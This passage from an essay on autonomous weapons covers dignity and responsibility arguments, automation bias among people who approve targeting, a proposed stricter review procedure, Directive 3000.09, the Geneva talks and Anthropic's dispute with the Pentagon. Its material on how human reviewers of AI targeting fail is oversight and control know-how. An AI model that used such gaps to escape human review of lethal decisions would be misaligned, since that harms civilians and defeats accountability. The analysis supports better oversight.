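Some objections to autonomous weapons would remain even if the weapons killed fewer innocent people. The best known concerns the dignity of the person killed. The human rights lawyer Heyns argues that a machine treats a person as a set of data, and that the victim cannot appeal to anyone for mercy. Peter Asaro makes a related argument in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012) by comparing a decision to kill with a trial. He argues that justice requires a person to consider the case and decide that killing is justified, so a process that leaves this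 out is unjust even if it reaches the same result.

The main reply to the dignity argument is that soldiers in war already kill people without considering them individually. Dieter Birnbacher, in *Are Autonomous Weapons Systems a Threat to Human Dignity?* (2016), doubts that it matters to the victims whether a person is aboard the aircraft that bombs them. A soldier killed by artillery had no chance to appeal to the gunner either. Anyone who makes the argument must therefore condemn much of ordinary warfare too, or explain why autonomous weapons are worse.

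In *Robots and Respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow reviews two rounds of debate between Arkin and his critics. He then argues that even in war, people must acknowledge their enemies as persons, and that sending a robot to kill them fails to do so. He concedes that the foundations for calling such weapons evil in themselves are "weaker than critics have sometimes maintained", but thinks they are strong enough to justify a ban. Because his argument depends on respect for persons, it is more convincing for a weapon that hunts people by their features than for a gun that shoots down missiles.

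If a machine is accurate enough, accepting the dignity argument might also mean that some people die because others insisted on a human decision. Heyns accepts that consequence. Someone who rejects it can still think that a machine's indifference is wrong, but less wrong than the extra deaths.

Sparrow made a separate argument about responsibility in *Killer Robots* (2007). Suppose an autonomous weapon attacks soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned that it could make mistakes, the commander may not have been able to predict what it would do, and nobody can meaningfully punish the weapon. Sparrow thinks a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for such deaths, so he considers it wrong to use the weapon if nobody can.

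Marcus Schulzke replies, in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013), that several people can share responsibility for what a weapon does. Developers answer for its design, and commanders answer for where and how they use it. Armies already hold commanders responsible for some crimes by their subordinates, even though commanders cannot fully predict their subordinates' behaviour either. This argument works well for a Harpy, whose users know that it attacks radars. It is less convincing for a trained model that fails in a way its makers could not have foreseen, because blaming the commander would be unfair.

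Human decisions can also leave nobody to blame. American investigators found no negligence by the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado. If that outcome is acceptable, Sparrow has to explain why it becomes unacceptable when software makes the mistake. One answer is that a human crew *could* have been negligent, and an inquiry could have found out. Another is that the prospect of punishment makes people careful, but that is a claim about outcomes, which evidence could disprove. Arkin lists assigning responsibility clearly among the problems his project has yet to solve.

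### Testing the claim about outcomes

Testing the claim that machines would wrongly kill fewer people requires comparing them directly with humans, and the Iraq survey provides only part of the human data. A useful test would give the same situations to soldiers on the spot, remote operators and software. Comparing soldiers with remote operators would show how much harm comes from soldiers being in danger. Comparing remote operators with software, using the same sensors and information, would show what difference removing the person makes. Arkin's case for autonomy depends on the second comparison, because remote control already removes the need for self-preservation.

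The situations would have to include armed civilians, wounded fighters and people surrendering in unexpected ways. Researchers would have to fix the software's threshold beforehand and use places absent from its training data. They would also need to count wrongful attacks and missed lawful targets separately, since a robot that never fired would make no wrongful attacks. The soldiers should have had training like that of the brigade in Iraq.

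An experiment cannot make people fear for their lives, so researchers would also need records from real fighting, and armies hold a great deal of drone and helmet-camera footage. Independent reviewers could judge who was a lawful target without knowing whether anyone fired, and the software could then assess the same scenes. The sample would have to include encounters in which soldiers held fire, or it would miss most acts of mercy. Reviewers would also need to record when soldiers spared a lawful target, and let others decide whether that counts as a failure.

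Even a good test of this kind would measure only ordinary errors. It could not show how often soldiers would refuse to take part in a massacre, because orders to commit one are rare and armies have reason to hide them. The best evidence about refusals is historical, from court martial records and the testimony of people like Thompson, and it will probably never yield a reliable rate.

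## What does a person need to correct a targeting error, and do the rules require it?

A person who approves strikes needs five things to catch a wrong nomination: time to examine it, information that does not come from the machine, authority to refuse without penalty, training in how the system fails, and an interface that prompts them to check. Past incidents and laboratory experiments support each condition, though researchers have tested few of the remedies on targeting decisions. The main rules and proposals on autonomous weapons call for human judgement or control in general terms and leave most of the five conditions to commanders.

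### Time and a second source

Extra time helps if new evidence may arrive or the reviewer can find some. Each time the American aircraft flew past the submarine B-59 without hitting it, the crew had more reason to think they were not under attack. By contrast, CIA reviewers discussed the Belgrade target at three meetings without finding the mistake. Every database the military checked listed the Chinese embassy at its old address, so a rule requiring ten minutes per target would not have protected the people inside.

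Independent information also doesn't help a person who ignores it. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) distinguish a weak form of automation bias, in which people follow the machine without looking at evidence against it, from a strong form, in which they see that evidence and follow the machine anyway. In a flight simulation they cite, an automated checklist wrongly told pilots to shut down an engine that was not on fire. Three-quarters of the pilots followed this advice, although the cockpit instruments contradicted it. A quarter made the same mistake with a traditional checklist.

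The remedy depends on which form the bias takes. A pilot who never looked at the instruments needs a display that makes their conflict with the checklist hard to miss, but one who looked and still trusted the checklist needs a better idea of how often it is wrong.

Jovchevski and colleagues would not call a mistake automation bias if the operator had no reasonable chance to check. In Gaza, some officers reportedly approved targets within seconds. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if those officers had no time to verify anything, the deaths resulted from wrongful use of the system. That would shift much of the blame from the officers to whoever set the pace of approvals.

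### Freedom to refuse

An officer who has the authority to reject a target nomination may still be reluctant to use it if the organisation demands a long written justification from anyone who departs from the software's recommendation. Jovchevski and colleagues expect people in that position to object less and less, even when they have good reasons. The prediction is plausible, but they do not cite a measurement of the effect in targeting.

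Investigations can create a similar imbalance. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had followed the rules, so American investigators cleared them. If a crew had held fire against a real missile, they might have died, and any survivors would have had to explain why they ignored the warning.

Reviewers should still be accountable for their decisions when the penalty for refusing is removed. In experiments by the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues, people who had to account for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors of both commission and omission than people who had to account only for a separate tracking task or for nothing. An army should therefore judge its reviewers by their wrong approvals and wrong refusals rather than by how many targets they process, although in war it may not discover either kind of error for months.

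### Practice with failures

Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards for people who use automated systems, based partly on the case of Tesla's driver-assistance software. Drivers often learned what the software could do by using it. Updates added new features and came with written notes, but drivers didn't have to pass a test. Even Tesla's then president wrote in 2016 that he had missed motorway exits while using Autopilot because he was absorbed in emails and calls.

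In another study they cite, drivers who first used a more capable automated system carried their trust over to other systems that might be less capable. Operators could do the same when an army moves its targeting software to a new country or retrains it on new data. An operator's qualification should probably lapse after a major change, at least until the operator has seen where the new version goes wrong.

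Experience alone does not provide this knowledge. Jovchevski and colleagues review research in which wrong AI suggestions made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms. In one study of pilots, the experienced ones were more likely to overlook problems the automation had not flagged.

Practising with a system that fails seems to work better. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Elin Bahner and colleagues had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with software that diagnosed faults. Participants who had seen wrong diagnoses during training checked more information before accepting later ones, but still not everything they should have. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka and colleagues found that training people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. A reviewer with such training might reject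 a wrong nomination but still fail to look for a clinic the software missed.

### A stricter review, step by step

Suppose an army redesigned the review of Christo, the man whom an analyst had three minutes to confirm as an enemy soldier in the Airwars story. It could use this procedure:

1. The analyst sees his calls, posts and intercepted message without the software's score, then records a judgement and how confident they are in it.
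2. The screen shows the score together with the best evidence against it, including the fact that nobody has checked the translation.
3. The analyst answers a question about the case, such as who else might have reason to drive past an enemy base three times.
4. If the analyst and the software disagree, a second analyst who has seen neither answer consults another source, such as a speaker of the dialect. The second analyst can veto the nomination.
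5. Rejecting the nomination takes no more paperwork than approving it.

Supervisors would also plant some false nominations in the queue to test whether reviewers catch them.

*To Trust or to Think* (2021) offers some evidence for the first step. Zana Buçinca and colleagues asked 199 people to replace ingredients in meals to cut carbohydrates, with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some designs made people decide before seeing the advice, wait for it or ask for it. Together, these designs reduced over-reliance more than showing the advice with an explanation did. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, and the benefit was greater for those who enjoy effortful thinking. A busy targeting staff might dislike the extra step enough to drop it.

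The counter-evidence in the second step comes from a proposal called "design for defeaters", which Jovchevski and colleagues discuss. An undercutting defeater gives a reason to distrust the machine's data. For the school in Minab, that could have been a note that the building's record was years old. A rebutting defeater gives evidence for a different conclusion, as a recent photograph showing the wall between the school and the base would have done. Jovchevski and colleagues think rebutting defeaters are better suited to automation bias. But too many warnings could overload people or teach them to dismiss every warning, and the paper leaves the right number for others to work out. The counter-evidence also needs its own source, because software that searches the same outdated database for reasons to doubt a nomination may find none.

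Questions like the one in the third step come from "reflection machines", which prompt users to explain or reconsider a decision. Researchers are exploring these in medicine and public safety. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that they don't help when a decision must be made within seconds, and that people can start answering compulsory questions without thinking. They suggest varying the questions and responding to what the person writes. That might keep an analyst thinking, but it would also take longer.

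The evidence suggests that a second reviewer helps little unless that person has different information. In *Automation Bias and Errors*, two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to follow wrong automated instructions or to miss events that the automation had not reported. Arkhipov seems to have helped on B-59 because he could see the American signals, so a veto should go to someone with a separate source of information.

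Airports already plant test errors. Their scanners can insert an image of a weapon into the X-ray of an ordinary bag and tell the screener afterwards that it was a test. Such tests are needed because people miss more things when those things are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching cluttered pictures missed 7 per cent of the objects they were looking for when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. People who review the nominations of highly precise targeting software face the same problem, because few of those nominations are wrong.

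Planted errors would also measure how often reviewers catch mistakes. If they catch 10 out of 50, their true detection rate is probably between 11 and 33 per cent, which is a rough estimate but far better than none. The planted errors must resemble real ones, such as a school still listed as a barracks. A planted target that reached a weapon by mistake could kill someone. It would be safer to test reviewers on old cases in a separate queue, though they might be more careful if they guessed it was a test.

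None of the experiments with cadets and military personnel described earlier tested planted errors, a second reviewer's veto or reflection prompts. An army could try them on past cases whose outcomes it knows, giving one group the ordinary screen and another the new procedure. The army would have to measure how many mistakes each group caught, how many lawful targets each group refused and how long each group took.

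### When is human control meaningful?

Campaigners and diplomats often demand meaningful human control without agreeing on what it means. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it. The "tracking" condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The "tracing" condition requires its actions to be traceable to at least one person who understands what the system can do and recognises their moral responsibility for its effects.

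Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy trucks carrying ammunition, but one of them is now carrying wounded soldiers. The commander would have a strong reason to spare that truck. If the drone attacks it anyway, the system has failed the tracking condition. If a reviewer notices the wounded and stops the attack, the drone and reviewer together have met the condition in this case.

The same drone could satisfy tracking by sparing the truck and still fail tracing, if the officer who launched it did not know what it could recognise and its engineers never expected anyone to use it on a crowded road. Nobody would then have understood the weapon well enough to take responsibility for using it there.

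Neither condition requires a person to approve every shot. A crew that switches on a ship's defensive gun in open water, knows what the gun will attack and watches for friendly aircraft could satisfy both. An officer who approves an attack on a suspected militant after checking only that the target is male may satisfy neither, because the officer would also have approved an attack on a male civil defence worker.

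The tracking condition is harder to apply when the people in charge have bad reasons. Software that enforces a limit of 20 civilian deaths per strike responds to its commanders' reasons, so it can be under human control in the ordinary sense even if its targeting is inhumane. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can reply that only the relevant *moral* reasons count, but then people must agree on those reasons before they can agree on whether the control is meaningful.

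Jovchevski and colleagues also think that when a person defers to a machine despite evidence against it, a resulting wrongful death is morally more troubling than the same death caused by a weapon that had openly been given the decision. The reviewer was there to consider the particular case, and the fact that the machine is usually right does not justify killing this particular person.

That is persuasive if the reviewer set aside specific evidence that the target was a civilian, but less so if the evidence was weak and the machine had an excellent record in similar conditions, because the record is also evidence about the case. Jovchevski and colleagues do allow a reviewer to follow the machine after thinking critically about its recommendation.

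### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its policy section touches on all five conditions but does not fully require any of them.

| Condition | What the policy section requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
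| Time | A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its users intended, or else stop or ask for more input | How long a person has to decide |
| Independent information | Relevant staff must be able to understand and audit the data sources | Whether they have a source the system does not use |
| Authority to refuse | Operators must have clear procedures for turning functions on and off | Whether refusing an attack carries a penalty |
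| Training | The military must establish training for each system | Whether operators practise with its failures |
| Interface | Displays must be easy to understand and show what the system is doing | Whether they prompt operators to question it |

The interface rule would help an operator who does not know whether the weapon is waiting for permission, but not necessarily one who understands the display and believes a wrong label on it.

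The directive has stronger requirements for testing before a weapon enters service. Tests must be realistic and include enemies who adapt. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and from three again before use. A weapon needs another review if changes to its algorithms, targets or surroundings take it outside what the officials approved. This emphasis makes sense for a weapon whose targets nobody will check after launch.

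The review exempts semi-autonomous weapons, as well as supervised weapons that defend bases, vehicles or ships by attacking objects rather than people. Human Rights Watch criticises the directive for also allowing certain waivers of the review and leaving key terms ambiguous. Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that the revision turned a vague review process into a workable procedure without imposing major new limits. These assessments are compatible, since a clearer procedure can make it easier to approve a weapon.

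A larger gap for the cases in Gaza and Iran is that the directive applies only to weapons, which on an ordinary reading excludes software that just recommends targets. Such software must still meet other Pentagon policies, and officers who use it must obey the law of war, but the directive does not require senior officials to review it. A force could put a new drone through two rounds of approval and then choose its targets from a list that neither round examined.

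The rules may be changing. In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum ordering an update of the directive (Constantin, 2026, *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*). Just Security puts the deadline at 90 days, which would have ended in early September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. Also in June, a Senate committee approved rules for autonomous weapons and military AI in its version of the annual defence bill. The rules emphasise human judgement and ultimate human responsibility, while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The Washington Sun reported that Congress was still debating the bill in early December.

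### The talks in Geneva

Countries have held talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular weapons through separate agreements called protocols. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has proposed the most specific limits. In 2021 it called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects users cannot adequately predict. It would allow others only with limits on their targets, location, duration and scale, and with supervision that lets a person intervene in time. These rules directly address a supervisor's time and authority to intervene. They also reduce what a supervisor has to understand, because a weapon that attacks only military objects where no civilians are present can make fewer kinds of mistake.

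The states' own draft has been less definite. In 2025 the chair of the convention's expert group proposed text calling for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which could cover all five conditions or very few, depending on who decides what a situation requires. In September 2026 the group adopted a report that *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes as heavily watered down.

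Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, asked the convention's review conference in November to start negotiating binding rules. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported such rules or were open to them, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The text grew weaker over the last few days of talks. Løvold, who supports a treaty, writes that a "protocol" became an "instrument", which did not have to be binding. At about two on the final morning, delegates were still considering a promise to negotiate "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, after Russian objections, that phrase was gone and "negotiate" had become "elaborate".

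The states agreed to draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and decide later whether it will be binding. Farge (2026) reports in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* that the Swiss chair called this a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks, while a diplomat from a country that wanted new laws called it "disappointing but could have been much worse". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. For now, the agreement does not require states to give a reviewer more time, better information or anything else on the list of five.

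### Why some states resist

Humanitarian law already prohibits attacks on civilians with any weapon and requires commanders to take feasible steps to verify their targets. These rules lend some support to the United States, Russia and Israel, which argue that existing law is sufficient, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026). But the law does not specify how many minutes a reviewer needs or what information the reviewer should have, so a commander who gives officers 20 seconds per target can argue that no more was feasible. The Red Cross argues that the law does not sufficiently address the specific risks of autonomous weapons.

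A better argument against requiring human approval for every attack is that the right amount of control depends on the circumstances. According to Just Security, American diplomats said in 2016 that they had deliberately left "appropriate" human judgement flexible for this reason. A ship's crew may not have time to approve each shot at incoming missiles, and jamming can cut a drone off from its operator.

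This is a strong objection to a fixed rule requiring approval, but a weak one to binding rules in general. The ICRC's limits would allow a supervised gun to defend a ship against missiles. A treaty could require approval for attacks on people and allow automatic defence against missiles, or require planned attacks to undergo checks that would be impractical in an emergency.

The United States prefers guidelines and had proposed five years of talks towards a non-binding agreement. Guidelines are easier to revise than binding rules as technology changes, but states can also ignore them more easily. Russia has argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests. Both countries develop autonomous weapons and want fewer limits on doing so, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

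Verification would also be difficult. The same drone can wait for an operator's approval or attack without it, depending on how its users set it up. A state that obeyed a treaty might not know whether its enemy had changed that setting. This would be a reason to limit what outsiders can observe more easily, such as whether a weapon attacks people and how long it stays active.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

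The United States and China have agreed on a narrower principle, the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House said Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed it when they met in Peru on 16 November 2024. It was the first time the two leaders had done so together. The statement is not a treaty and has no means of verification.

The agreement rules out giving an AI the final decision but does not mention any of the five conditions. A president with eight minutes, a single source of warning and an AI recommending retaliation could still make a decision that complies with its wording. The agreement also wouldn't cover Petrov's work, since he only gave advice. A fuller agreement might require a second, independent warning system, or ban any AI recommendation to launch. Both would be harder to verify than a promise about who decides.

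### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also try to set limits through its contracts. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and declared the company a supply-chain risk. According to Constantin, Trump's June memorandum went further, barring companies from disabling AI models that the military has deployed.

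Two courts reached different results under different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one, accepting the government's argument that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The Next Web reported that Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

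The appeals court's reasoning makes it harder to rely on the supplier for safeguards. A company that could stop its model from choosing human targets could also, in principle, stop the model during a battle, and the Pentagon does not want to depend on the company's decision. But if the military alone controls the software, the military also decides whether the person approving a strike gets a second source of information, a few more minutes or a way to refuse.
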